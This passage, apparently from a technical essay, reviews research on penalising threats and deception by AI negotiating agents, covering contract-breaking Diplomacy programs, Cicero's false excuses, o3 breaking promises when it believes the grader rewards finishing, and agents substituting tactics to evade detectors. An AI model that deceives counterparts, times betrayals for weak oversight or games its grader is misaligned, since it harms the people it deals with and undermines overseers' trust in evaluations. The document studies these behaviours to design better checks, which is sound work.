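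Programs that made contracts and kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as programs that couldn't communicate. Another type of program, the Conditional Deviator, won two to three times as often as the programs that kept their contracts. It agreed to a contract, assumed that its partner would keep it, and then looked for its own best move, whether or not the contract allowed that move.

Kramár and colleagues then gave the other players a way to retaliate. A Sanctioning Agent keeps its own contracts, but once another player has broken a contract with it, it spends the rest of the game choosing moves that maximise

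Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is its own estimated chance of winning and Vⱼ is the contract-breaker's. With α set to 1, hurting the contract-breaker's chances counted as much as improving its own. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

A program that breaks contracts at every opportunity provokes this retaliation early. So the researchers built a Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, each in more than 40,000 games against six Sanctioning Agents, and picked the pair with which the agent won most often.

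| Result for the best thresholds | Peace contracts | Contracts on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Advantage in wins over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Share of games with a break that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The advantage is tiny. If every game has one winner, 1.7% more wins means winning about 14.5% of games when each opponent wins about 14.3%. The much higher share of wins in the last row probably includes many games the program would have won anyway, because it breaks its word only when its rivals are already weak.

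Breaking agreements benefited the program throughout the game against trusting partners, but only near the end against Sanctioning Agents. The program saved this tactic for when retaliation was weakest rather than adopting a different one. This is good evidence that punishment affects the timing of broken agreements.

The Diplomacy work isn't evidence about a reward penalty on words, because the neural networks stayed frozen, the researchers tuned only two numbers, and the punishment came from other players' moves. That punishment was also less dependable than a deduction built into the training program. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a summary of the work for general readers, note that players may stop punishing when it harms their own results too much.

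A reward penalty doesn't weaken towards the end of a conversation, so it doesn't give the agent a reason to save its threats for the last message. But the detector may be less reliable in some cases, for example in long conversations or when threats are worded indirectly. An average like 99.8% would hide threats concentrated in those cases, so the developer should break the results down by turn, conversation length and how much the counterpart needs the deal.

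### Cicero's silences and excuses

Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero negotiated in English, under a constraint on what it could say. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), entered it in 40 online games against 82 people, and its average score of 25.8% was more than double theirs. It produced its messages in four steps:

1. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves.
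2. A language model that had learned to imitate messages from human games wrote candidate messages to fit those moves.
3. Filters removed candidates that made no sense, contradicted the moves or would lower Cicero's expected result, for instance by revealing an attack to its victim.
4. Whenever Cicero sent or received a message, the planning program chose its moves afresh. At the end of the turn, Cicero played the latest choice.

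Cicero's messages matched its moves fairly closely. Experts judged about 93% of the language model's messages to be consistent with the plan, even before filtering. In a separate test, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the messages it should have caught. Bakhtin and colleagues described the result as "largely honest and helpful" to the people Cicero spoke with.

The design still allowed Cicero to mislead other players. Cicero kept revising its moves, so a promise could be honest when sent but false by the end of the turn, and nothing required Cicero to correct it. The planning program also chose moves only for the current turn. A model that imitated human players supplied the moves for later turns, so a promise about next year had no connection to what Cicero would decide then.

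Filtering also led Cicero to stay silent. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes this in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about unexpected AI behaviour. When Cicero planned to attack a player, all of its candidate messages were honest about the attack. The filter rejected them all because sending any of them would have hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero sent nothing. If it still planned to work with that player afterwards, it often opened the next turn with something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players often accepted this as an honest mistake and kept cooperating, at least if Cicero hadn't already used the excuse on them.

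The excuse was false, but it made no claim about future moves, so a check that compares messages with moves would not catch it. Zijlstra presumes that the language model learned it from human games, where people often make such excuses after a silence.

This is the clearest case of substitution in the evidence, because Cicero's design explains each step from the constraint to the silence. However, the account is one expert's recollection, without counts, and nobody reports testing Cicero without the constraint to see whether it went silent less often. Dharna and colleagues also present the behaviour as learned through reinforcement learning, which is doubtful because reinforcement learning trained the planning program without any dialogue, and the language model only imitated people. The silence came from a filter that the designers had added to protect Cicero's plans.

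A reward penalty could lead a trained agent to say nothing when asked a question. If threats and lies reduce its reward and a frank answer would lose it the deal, silence will score best.

### What Cicero's games with people showed

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the published games for their survey *AI Deception* and found messages that were harder to excuse than silence. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the promise after agreeing to the invasion.

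They are right that a change of mind is a poor explanation, but premeditation isn't the only other one. The promise was about what France would do if an invasion happened, possibly on a later turn, and Cicero's statements about later turns weren't tied to its own planning. The effect on England was the same either way. In another game, a player asked where Cicero had been during a ten-minute technical failure, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This lie, like the excuse about the missed message, wasn't about moves.

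Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, organised 24 new games to measure how common such behaviour was. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other places. The people knew that a program was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games. A separate program extracted the moves promised in each message and compared them with the sender's actual moves.

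| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | People | 6,960 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% |
| People | Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| People | People | 2,276 | 1.5% |

Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, but players marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

The players' suspicions were unreliable, so they don't show that the players had noticed deception missing from the count of broken commitments. The players marked 162 of one another's messages as lies, but the senders had labelled only five of those as lies. The players also became good at recognising Cicero as the game went on, and may have trusted it less because it was a program.

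Only 51% of the broken commitments that the study flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. The count could also miss a broken alliance when the players had never named a specific move, and it could not include a message that Cicero didn't send. The study therefore confirms that Cicero rarely did what its design discouraged, but it doesn't measure how often Cicero withheld a warning or invented an excuse instead. A developer who tests a penalised negotiator only for threats will likewise not learn how often it uses other tactics in their place.

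### A detector that played no part in training

The developer also needs a detector that the agent hasn't learned to evade. For example, the developer could use another company's model to judge whether a message suggests that refusing would leave the buyer worse off than if the buyer had never met the agent. This test is broader than looking for threats.

Suppose the share of negotiations flagged by the training detector falls from 20% to 1%, while the share flagged by the new detector falls only from 24% to 15%. The agent is then still applying most of the pressure, but in wording that the training detector misses. If the new detector's share falls to 2%, the agent has largely stopped making threats, although it may have started bluffing instead.

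The developer must also not use the new detector to choose between penalty sizes or saved versions of the agent. Picking the version with the fewest flags favours agents that happen to evade this detector too, so the detector is no longer an independent test.

A detector that reads messages cannot flag what an agent leaves out. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this problem in a test of customer-service agents whose employers profit by refusing what customers are owed. The test first checks that the agent knows what the customer is entitled to, then records whether the agent ever mentioned the entitlement and whether it lied about it. A negotiation test could similarly have the buyer ask a direct question, such as whether the seller has other customers, and count how often the seller avoids answering.

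### A run without messages

The sellers trained by Miceli-Barone and colleagues kept their high prices even without messages. A developer can test for substitution in the same way, by running both the payoff-trained agent and the penalised agent with and without messages. The prices in this table are invented.

| Seller | Price with messages | Price without | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
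| Trained on payoff alone | $1.70 | $1.50 | Its words earn it 20 cents |
| Penalised, outcome A | $1.70 | $1.50 | Other words have replaced the threats |
| Penalised, outcome B | $1.70 | $1.70 | Tougher offers have replaced the threats |
| Penalised, outcome C | $1.50 | $1.50 | Nothing that raises the price has replaced the threats |

In outcome A, the new words could be honest arguments, so the developer still has to check their claims. In outcome B, the developer also has to check the deal rate.

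With some agents, the test will show that words matter very little. When Shah and colleagues allowed only numbers in the house sale, the median price for each of their four models changed by at most $500, in a range of $10,000. The invented outside options may have affected individual negotiations, but they had little effect on the typical price.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found a similar result with Cicero. They had seven copies play one another in 180 games, with three able to send messages and four silent. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves helped most, gaining a copy about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), with an uncertainty range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero apparently won through its moves, so being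 relatively honest in its messages may not have hurt its results much. However, people might respond to messages more than copies of Cicero do.

### The other side's payoff

A developer can't list every substitute tactic in advance, but most work by taking something from the other side. Suppose the payoff-trained rice seller threatens in 20% of its negotiations and gets $1.80 in those and $1.50 in the rest. Its average price is $1.56, which leaves the buyer 44 cents of the surplus. If the penalty removes the threats and nothing replaces them, the buyer's average should rise to 50 cents. If the average stays at 44 cents, the seller is getting the money in some other way.

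Failed talks have to count as zero in this comparison. Otherwise a seller that drives away half its customers could look harmless because the remaining ones paid a fair price.

The buyer's payoff can also reveal a change that doesn't show up in a count of tactics. In the customer-service study, a lie generally counts as successful only if the customer doesn't notice it and doesn't receive what the company owes. Fine-tuning a model on examples graded for deception did not make it lie more often under commercial pressure, but its lies succeeded more often in conversations without that pressure. A penalised negotiator could likewise bluff as often as before but gain more from each bluff.

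The developer can't tell from a change in payoff alone what caused it. A seller may keep its price up honestly because it has learned to explain the quality of its rice, and a seller that has become timid will leave the buyer with more money even if it still bluffs. To tell these cases apart, the developer can rerun conversations with and without a suspicious message, the same method used to estimate what a threat earns.

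### A run in which the agent believes the tactic isn't scored

An agent might also avoid threats only where it expects a penalty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this and applies it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

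| Version of the model | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The copies differed only in what they had read, so the difference in their behaviour shows that beliefs about the grader affected what the model did. The effect was much larger late in training, which suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The late version that believed the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents.

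The experiment involved neither bargaining nor a penalty on broken promises, so it can't show that such a penalty makes an agent honest only under observation. It does show that a model can break promises rarely or almost always, depending on what it believes is being graded. A developer who tests only under the training conditions wouldn't see the difference.

Telling the agent in its instructions that nobody is scoring it would take less work, but Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The developer also needs both copies, because the documents can change behaviour just by drawing attention to a topic. In the early version, promise-breaking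 fell well below its original rate in both copies, probably because all the documents discussed honesty.

The developer would tell one copy of the penalised agent that the grader deducts reward for threats, and another copy that the grader scores only the price. The developer would then count each copy's threats and possible substitutes, such as invented rival customers. If the copy told that only the price counts makes more threats and invents fewer customers, the agent has been using invented customers in place of threats, which would be direct evidence of substitution within a single agent. However, a small model may not know what a grader is, so finding no difference between its copies would mean little.

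## Measuring what the penalty costs in bargaining strength

Suppose the rice seller has stopped making threats and nothing has taken their place. Whoever deploys it will want to know how much worse its deals have become. The obvious measure is its share of the surplus, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* defines as

(p − s) / (b − s)

for a sale at price p, where s is the seller's reservation price and b is the buyer's. At $1.60, the rice seller's share is 0.60. But a failed negotiation has no price and therefore no share, and a penalty can change how many negotiations fail.

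### Why an average over deals misleads

The table compares four versions of the seller using invented figures. The last two columns are averages over all negotiations, where a failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides.

| Seller | Deal rate | Seller's share in deals | Seller's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on payoff alone | 80% | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Penalised, became stubborn | 60% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
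| Penalised, became flexible | 96% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Penalised, became timid | 80% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Across all negotiations, the flexible seller earns slightly more than the one trained on payoff alone, and the stubborn seller earns 0.07 less. A developer who looked only at completed deals would wrongly conclude that the stubborn seller was the strongest and that flexibility had reduced earnings by 0.10 of the surplus.

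An agent's average share of the surplus across completed deals can rise even if it bargains exactly as before in those deals. Suppose a seller gets 0.80 of the surplus from each of 50 easy customers and 0.40 from each of 50 difficult ones, an average of 0.60. If it drives away 40 of the difficult customers, its average rises to 0.73, although it earns no more from any remaining customer.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, something similar happened to the smallest seller, a model with 2.3 billion parameters. After training at the standard learning rate, it earned about 0.025 more than its untrained version in the negotiations that both closed, on a scale from its worst possible contract (0) to its best (1). Its overall score rose by only 0.001, because it closed fewer deals.

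That overall score counts a failed negotiation as −0.3, and this choice affects which seller in the table ranks higher. At −0.3, the stubborn seller would average 0.33, just below the timid seller's 0.34. At zero, the stubborn seller would lead by 0.45 to 0.40. Zero makes sense for the rice seller, because the surplus counts only what it gains over selling elsewhere. A business that loses the customer for good might prefer a negative number, but it should choose one before it sees the results.

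Some negotiations should end without a deal. In about 35% of the scenarios in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the seller's lowest acceptable price is above the buyer's highest, so any deal violates at least one side's limit. Among the five untrained models in the study, sellers made this mistake in 0% to 2.3% of such scenarios. An agent that has learned to give way might make it more often. If the developer pools these scenarios with the rest, the bad deals will raise the overall deal rate and look like an improvement.

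When the same five models played 15,000 negotiations against one another, the model with the largest share of the surplus also had the highest deal rate. It opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps. The most accommodating buyer had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate. These are differences between models, so they don't prove that toughness causes deals, but they suggest that an agent made timid by a penalty could lose deals as well as money.

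### Who gets what the agent loses

The timid seller in the table earns 0.12 less than the seller trained on payoff alone, and its buyers earn 0.12 more. The stubborn seller earns 0.07 less, and its buyers earn 0.13 less. The seller's owner would dislike both results, but someone who wanted the penalty to protect buyers would welcome the timid seller and reject the stubborn one. The developer therefore needs to report the other side's payoff as well as the agent's.

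In a sale with only a price to settle, one side's gain within a deal is always the other's loss. But in a contract with several terms, a seller can give up a term it cares little about in return for one it values more. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, after training at the standard learning rate, the buyer's losses were 88% and 93% of what the two largest sellers gained. At three times that rate, the figures were 55% and 48%, and the two sides' combined payoff rose. A penalised agent might likewise make up for lost threats by finding better trades, which would be good for everyone.

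Plotting each deal by both sides' payoffs makes these cases easy to see. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) does this for language models' agreements on 160 tasks. It counts a deal as efficient if the two payoffs add up to nearly the maximum possible, and as also fair if their product is at least 0.20. In a fully efficient deal, this means each side gets at least about 28%. Claude reached efficient deals most often, 21.2% of the time, but only 8.5% were also fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%. Averaging the agent's payoff would hide this difference.

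### Opponents who use threats

A penalised agent will meet counterparts that have no penalty. The extortion that Weis and colleagues observed is a reason to check whether the agent gives in to these counterparts.

The nearest existing test is in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where a trained buyer faced an insulting seller whose instructions included making threats. The paper describes the buyer as resilient against hostile sellers and reports that it still captured more of the surplus than general-purpose reasoning models, which often collapsed. But the buyer was not penalized for its own tactics, so the result can't show whether a penalty would have weakened the buyer.

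A developer can measure how much the penalty weakens an agent by running the payoff-trained agent and the penalised agent against the same counterpart, once with threats from the counterpart and once without. Suppose the payoff-trained agent's average payoff falls from 0.52 to 0.45 when the counterpart threatens, and the penalised agent's falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The penalty then lowers the average payoff by 0.02 without threats and by 0.15 with them. The counterpart should be equally stubborn in both versions, so that any difference comes from the threats alone. It should also be willing to carry out some of its threats, since giving in to those can be sensible.

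### A penalty for misleading house buyers

Nobody appears to have measured these costs for a penalty on threats. The most detailed figures for a similar penalty come from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, in which Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to mislead people less. They studied four tasks:

- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to come to a house showing. Five facts matter, such as whether the house has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet.
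- A nutritionist advises a patient on five possible ways to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate some or all of a $2 bonus. The facts include an unflattering one, that only 65% of donations directly help children.
- Two agents divide books, hats and balls, as in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues.

Their measure of deception, belief misalignment, looks at what the listener ends up believing. A language model estimates the listener's beliefs at the start and after each of the speaker's messages. The score is

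M = (final errors − initial errors) / n

where the errors are the facts that the listener has wrong and n is the number of messages from the speaker. In one example, the house is big, in a quiet neighbourhood and has a backyard, but it has no garage or basement. The buyer begins by assuming that it has all five features, which makes two errors. After three updates the buyer has everything right, so M = (0 − 2)/3 = −0.67. A negative score means that the speaker left the listener better informed.

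Because the measure is based on beliefs, it can detect deception that contains no false statement. In another example, a customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up believing the laptop has all five desired features, when it has two. A judging model that counted deceptive statements found none.

Because the measure divides by n, the number of messages, an agent trained on it could lower its score by adding harmless messages. For example, a speaker who creates two false beliefs in two messages scores 1.0, but would score only 0.2 if the conversation ran to ten messages with the same two false beliefs.

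Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were, to see whether the measure matches human judgement. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, the highest of five measures. The next highest, at 0.74, was a measure of how far beliefs move in any direction. With only 60 dialogues, the true correlation for belief misalignment could plausibly be between about 0.67 and 0.87, so its lead is uncertain.

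Belief misalignment would not work as a measure of threats. A seller who sincerely threatens to turn the stallholders against a buyer gives that buyer a true belief, so the measure would count the threat as information. The study is useful here for its findings on lost bargaining strength.

### Did honesty cost the seller anything?

The training used only the house task and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model first learned from example dialogues, and most versions were then trained further with KTO, REINFORCE or PPO. The table gives the main results, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

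| Model | Task reward | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for task reward and less deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| KTO, for less deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| REINFORCE, for less deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, for less deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

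The main result is a fall in misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11, a reduction of 77.6%. A later version of the paper, *Deception in Dialogue*, repeats this figure. The improvement is large, but the percentage depends on where zero is set on the scale. Raw scores for the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If that range was rescaled linearly to run from 0 to 1, a seller that left the buyer's beliefs unchanged would score 0.67. In that case, buyers usually ended up better informed than they began even with the standard model, which scored 0.49.

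Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that the improvement came "without significant sacrifice to task performance". Rewards varied a lot within each model, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.26, but that doesn't make the gap unimportant. If the standard deviations describe the spread between conversations, then with 100 conversations per model the gap would be about four standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce.

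The penalty may not have caused the loss. The model trained with KTO for task reward alone also scored 0.40, and adding the aim of less deception left the reward almost unchanged at 0.41 while misalignment fell from 0.44 to 0.29. This is the fairest comparison in the table because both runs use the same algorithm. Taken at face value, it suggests that something about the training other than the penalty lowered the reward.

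The reward-only run was meant to raise the task reward, but it ended up 0.12 below the supervised model. A seller that hasn't learned to profit from deception has no such profit to lose, so we can't use this comparison to estimate how much a penalty would reduce the task reward of a seller that has. The comparison is also of little help in interpreting the PPO result, since there is no PPO run for task reward alone.

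It is also unclear how much task success counted in the PPO model's reward. The paper describes a reward that combines task success with a deception penalty, but the label on the PPO run mentions only deception. The appendix lists learning rates and a KL coefficient of 0.01, but no formula or weight for combining the two terms. If the PPO run had no task reward, it corresponds to keeping only the penalty in R = U − λD, and its 0.40 doesn't show how much a moderate λ would weaken bargaining.

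Supervised training on filtered dialogues looks better than any of the KTO runs. It kept the reward at 0.52 and reached a misalignment of 0.25, while KTO's misalignment was higher even at much lower reward. PPO lowered misalignment by a further 0.14 but also lowered the reward by 0.12. The equivalent for threats would be to remove conversations that contain them from the example set before any reinforcement learning. This is simple enough to be worth trying before adding a penalty.

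Merely telling a model to be truthful was less reliable. This lowered misalignment in some models but raised it from 0.49 to 0.65 in the standard 8-billion-parameter model.

The PPO result is hard to interpret because PPO trained the model to lower the same measure that the test used. The model may have learned only to score well with that particular belief-estimating model. The human ratings don't show whether this happened, because they cover dialogues from before the training.

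The other difficulty is the task reward. Only 19% of the house dialogues in the dataset ended in agreement, but the average reward was 0.53, so the reward can't simply be the share of buyers who agreed to visit. The researchers also made sure that the house never fully matched the buyer's wishes. An honest seller should therefore lose some visits that a dishonest one would get, and those lost visits save buyers a wasted trip. We can't distinguish these losses from the results of clumsy selling without a separate figure for the buyer's payoff.

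### A sales agent steered towards honesty

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) measured the trade-off between honesty and sales across a range of behaviour. One language model played a salesperson who knew a product's benefits and drawbacks. Another played a customer who had heard a rumour about one drawback and asked about it over three rounds. One judge scored the seller's honesty from 1 to 10 by comparing its statements with the facts. A second judge, who didn't know the facts, scored the product's appeal on a ten-point scale.

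The researchers gave the seller 20 personalities, ranging from one that would do anything to make a sale to one that valued long-term customers. More honest sellers had lower sales scores. The best combinations of honesty and sales form a frontier, along which a seller can become more honest only by lowering its sales score.

The researchers then used a method called steering to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. They ran the model on 200 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for a lie and the other for the truth, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. They used the differences to find a direction in these numbers that separates honesty from lying, then pushed the seller's activations towards honesty while it wrote its messages.

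Steered sellers usually lost some sales, but fewer than sellers who became equally honest through a change of personality, so steering improved the trade-off between honesty and sales. In one example, the seller was offering a bicycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. The original seller told a customer with sensitive skin to "rest assured" and admitted the problem only in its next answer. The steered seller mentioned it immediately, and scored 7 instead of 4 for honesty and 4 instead of 3 for sales.

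This is encouraging evidence that less deception need not reduce sales much, but the sales score is a judge's opinion, not a measure of actual purchases. The steered seller also still made things up, recommending two other helmets that weren't in the product facts. Because the researchers steered each personality at several strengths, they had more points from which to draw the new frontier. The best of many noisy scores tends to look better than the best of a few, so part of the shift may be luck.

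Steering also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 61.3% to 59.4% at a moderate strength. A developer who trains with a penalty should run a similar test, since the agent may get worse at tasks unrelated to threats.

### Runs that separate the penalty's cost from the cost of training

The main thing missing from the house-showing results is a successful reward-only run with the same algorithm. A developer of a penalised negotiator can avoid this gap with the following comparisons.

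| Version | Reward in training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Gives the strength before reinforcement learning |
| Payoff-trained | Payoff | Shows what training adds |
| Random penalty | Payoff, minus λ in randomly chosen negotiations | Shows the cost of a noisier reward |
| Penalised | Payoff, minus λ where the detector finds a threat | Shows the full cost |
| Payoff-trained with a filter | Payoff; software blocks threats during the test | Shows what threats are worth to an agent that hasn't adapted |

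The random penalty should occur as often as the real one at each stage of training. Suppose the payoff-trained seller averages 0.52, the seller with the random penalty 0.49 and the penalised seller 0.45. The real penalty has lowered the average by 0.07, but about 0.03 of that comes from disturbing the training and might disappear with better settings. The other 0.04 comes from what the seller has stopped saying, which includes honest warnings as well as threats.

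The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each version. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, tripling the rate improved the sellers' scores by 0.03 to 0.08 early in training, while the total gain from training at the standard rate ranged from 0.001 to 0.08. A developer who tuned only the payoff-trained agent could easily mistake the effect of a poor learning rate for bargaining strength lost to the penalty.

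Each version also needs several training runs. That study trained each seller once, so it couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. Its largest seller's score changed by 0.056 from one checkpoint to the next, which is a larger change than many penalties are likely to cause.

The test itself can use fewer negotiations, because all versions can face the same goods, price limits and buyers. The study gave every seller the same 1,152 negotiations and compared scores scenario by scenario. These came from only 64 random starting points, each reused across nine kinds of contract and two buyers, so the researchers based their margins of error on 64 groups instead of 1,152 separate results.

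At least one buyer should come from a different company's models than the training partners did. Otherwise, a penalised agent could look unharmed merely because it had learned its training partners' habits. A small seller trained at ten times the standard rate scored 0.175 higher against a buyer from its training partners' model family than against one from another family. For other sellers of that size, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08.

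### Plotting the trade-off for threats

The developer can plot each trained agent from these runs as a point, with the number of threats on one axis and the average payoff over all negotiations on the other. The points for different values of λ show the trade-off between the two. The figures here are invented, but they follow the earlier calculation, in which a penalty of 0.3 was too small to stop threats and a penalty of 1.2 stopped honest warnings as well as threats.

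| Agent | Threats per 100 negotiations | Seller's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| λ = 0.3 | 17 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| λ = 1.2 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Supervised training on threat-free dialogues | 6 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The supervised agent is off the frontier, because the agent with λ = 0.5 makes fewer threats and earns more. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.2 removes one more threat per hundred negotiations and lowers the seller's earnings by 0.11. The buyer gains only 0.01, so most of the seller's loss benefits neither side. Few developers would choose the larger penalty unless a single threat could do serious harm.

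The threat count should come from a detector that was not used in training. Even then, an agent that has switched from making threats to lying about having other customers would appear to have become harmless without losing any bargaining strength. A second plot, with the count of all tactics the developer objects to on the horizontal axis, would reveal the switch. So would a buyer's average result that failed to rise.

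The developer should plot every training run, not just the best one at each penalty size. If two runs with λ = 0.5 average 0.49 and 0.41, the apparent difference between λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5 means very little. After choosing a penalty from the plot, the developer can get a fairer estimate of how much bargaining strength it takes away by testing on new scenarios, because the chosen point probably scored well partly by luck.

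## Changing payoffs and consequences instead of penalising tactics

A penalty on threats depends on a detector that can tell a threat from an honest warning. Other methods instead change what a threat earns or what damage it does. A developer can make the agent's reward depend on how the other side fares. A marketplace can take customers away from sellers who attract complaints. The owner of an agent that receives threats can change how that agent responds to them. None of the experiments with these methods measured whether an agent made fewer threats, so their effect on threats has to be inferred from how they work.

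### Rewarding an even result

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, returned to the game in which two players divide books, hats and balls, and to the stubborn agents that Lewis and colleagues had trained on it. They attributed the stubbornness to the agents' training partner, a model that imitated human conversations. Nearly 80% of those conversations ended in agreement, so the model would agree to almost anything. In one conversation it accepted a division worth 8 points to the trained agent and 0 to itself. An agent trained against such a partner does not learn that people walk away.

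One of their remedies was to replace the agent's reward with a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to describe how people bargain:

U = x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

Here *x* is the agent's score and *y* is its partner's. The reward falls by *a* for each point the agent is behind and by *b* for each point it is ahead. When *a* and *b* are both 0, the reward is the agent's own score. Chawla and colleagues set both to 0.75 for their "fair" agents.

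For the rice seller, the table compares the fair formula with the earlier threat penalty of 0.3, using shares of the surplus as the scores.

| What the seller does | Price | Reward with threat penalty | Reward with fair formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens the buyer | $1.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Argues its case without a threat | $1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Invents a rival customer | $1.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
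| Never mentions that it could sell elsewhere | $1.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Gives way early | $1.20 | 0.20 | −0.25 |

With the fair formula, the seller earns the most reward by using arguments to reach $1.50, and inventing a customer earns it no more than making the threat. The training program needs to know both reservation prices, but it doesn't need to detect either tactic.

In a sale where only the price is negotiated, the weight b must be above 0.5 to have this effect. Beyond an even split, each extra cent for the seller is a cent less for the buyer, so the gap between them grows by two cents and the reward changes by 1 − 2b. At b = 0.25, a threat that brought in $1.80 would still score 0.65, compared with 0.50 for an even split.

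The formula penalises honest persuasion just as much. A seller that truthfully persuaded the buyer to pay $1.80 for unusually good rice would also score 0.35. Below an even split, the formula makes threats more attractive. Suppose a stubborn buyer has held the price at $1.20 and a threat would raise it to $1.50. A reward based on payoff alone would rise by 0.30, but the reward under the fair formula would rise by 0.75, from −0.25 to 0.50. An agent trained this way has little reason to seek more than half and a strong reason to use any means to get half. A developer who objects to threats about the stallholders, whatever price they lead to, would still need a detector for them.

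The fair formula also has a weakness when there are several things to divide. In one of the study's conversations with people, an agent took the ball and two of the three hats for 7 points and left its human partner the book, which was worth all 10 of the partner's points. The formula would score this excellent trade at 4.75, because the agent finished three points behind. It would score a 6–6 division at 6, although both players would be worse off.

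### Practising against a partner that won't give way

The other remedy kept the same reward but changed the training partner. Chawla and colleagues froze an agent that had already become stubborn through ordinary payoff training and used it as the partner for a new agent. If a conversation reached 20 messages, it counted as a failure and both sides scored 0. The new agent was still rewarded only for its own points, but refusing to compromise could now leave it with none.

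Six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three training partners, each negotiated with about 100 people. Failed talks count as 0 in these averages.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Imitation model | 5.6 | 4.7 | 80% |
| Own payoff | Fair agent | 5.2 | 4.6 | 76% |
| Own payoff | Stubborn agent | 5.9 | 6.2 | 90% |
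| Fair formula | Imitation model | 6.0 | 5.7 | 95% |
| Fair formula | Fair agent | 6.0 | 5.9 | 94% |
| Fair formula | Stubborn agent | 5.8 | 5.6 | 95% |

The agents' own scores didn't differ significantly, so neither remedy measurably weakened the agent against people. People earned about 1.5 points more against the payoff-trained agent that had practised with a stubborn partner than against the one trained in the usual way, a difference of more than three standard errors. They were also more satisfied with the outcome, rating it 4.0 out of 5 instead of 3.6. People who negotiated with the fair agents gave higher ratings still, at 4.2 to 4.3.

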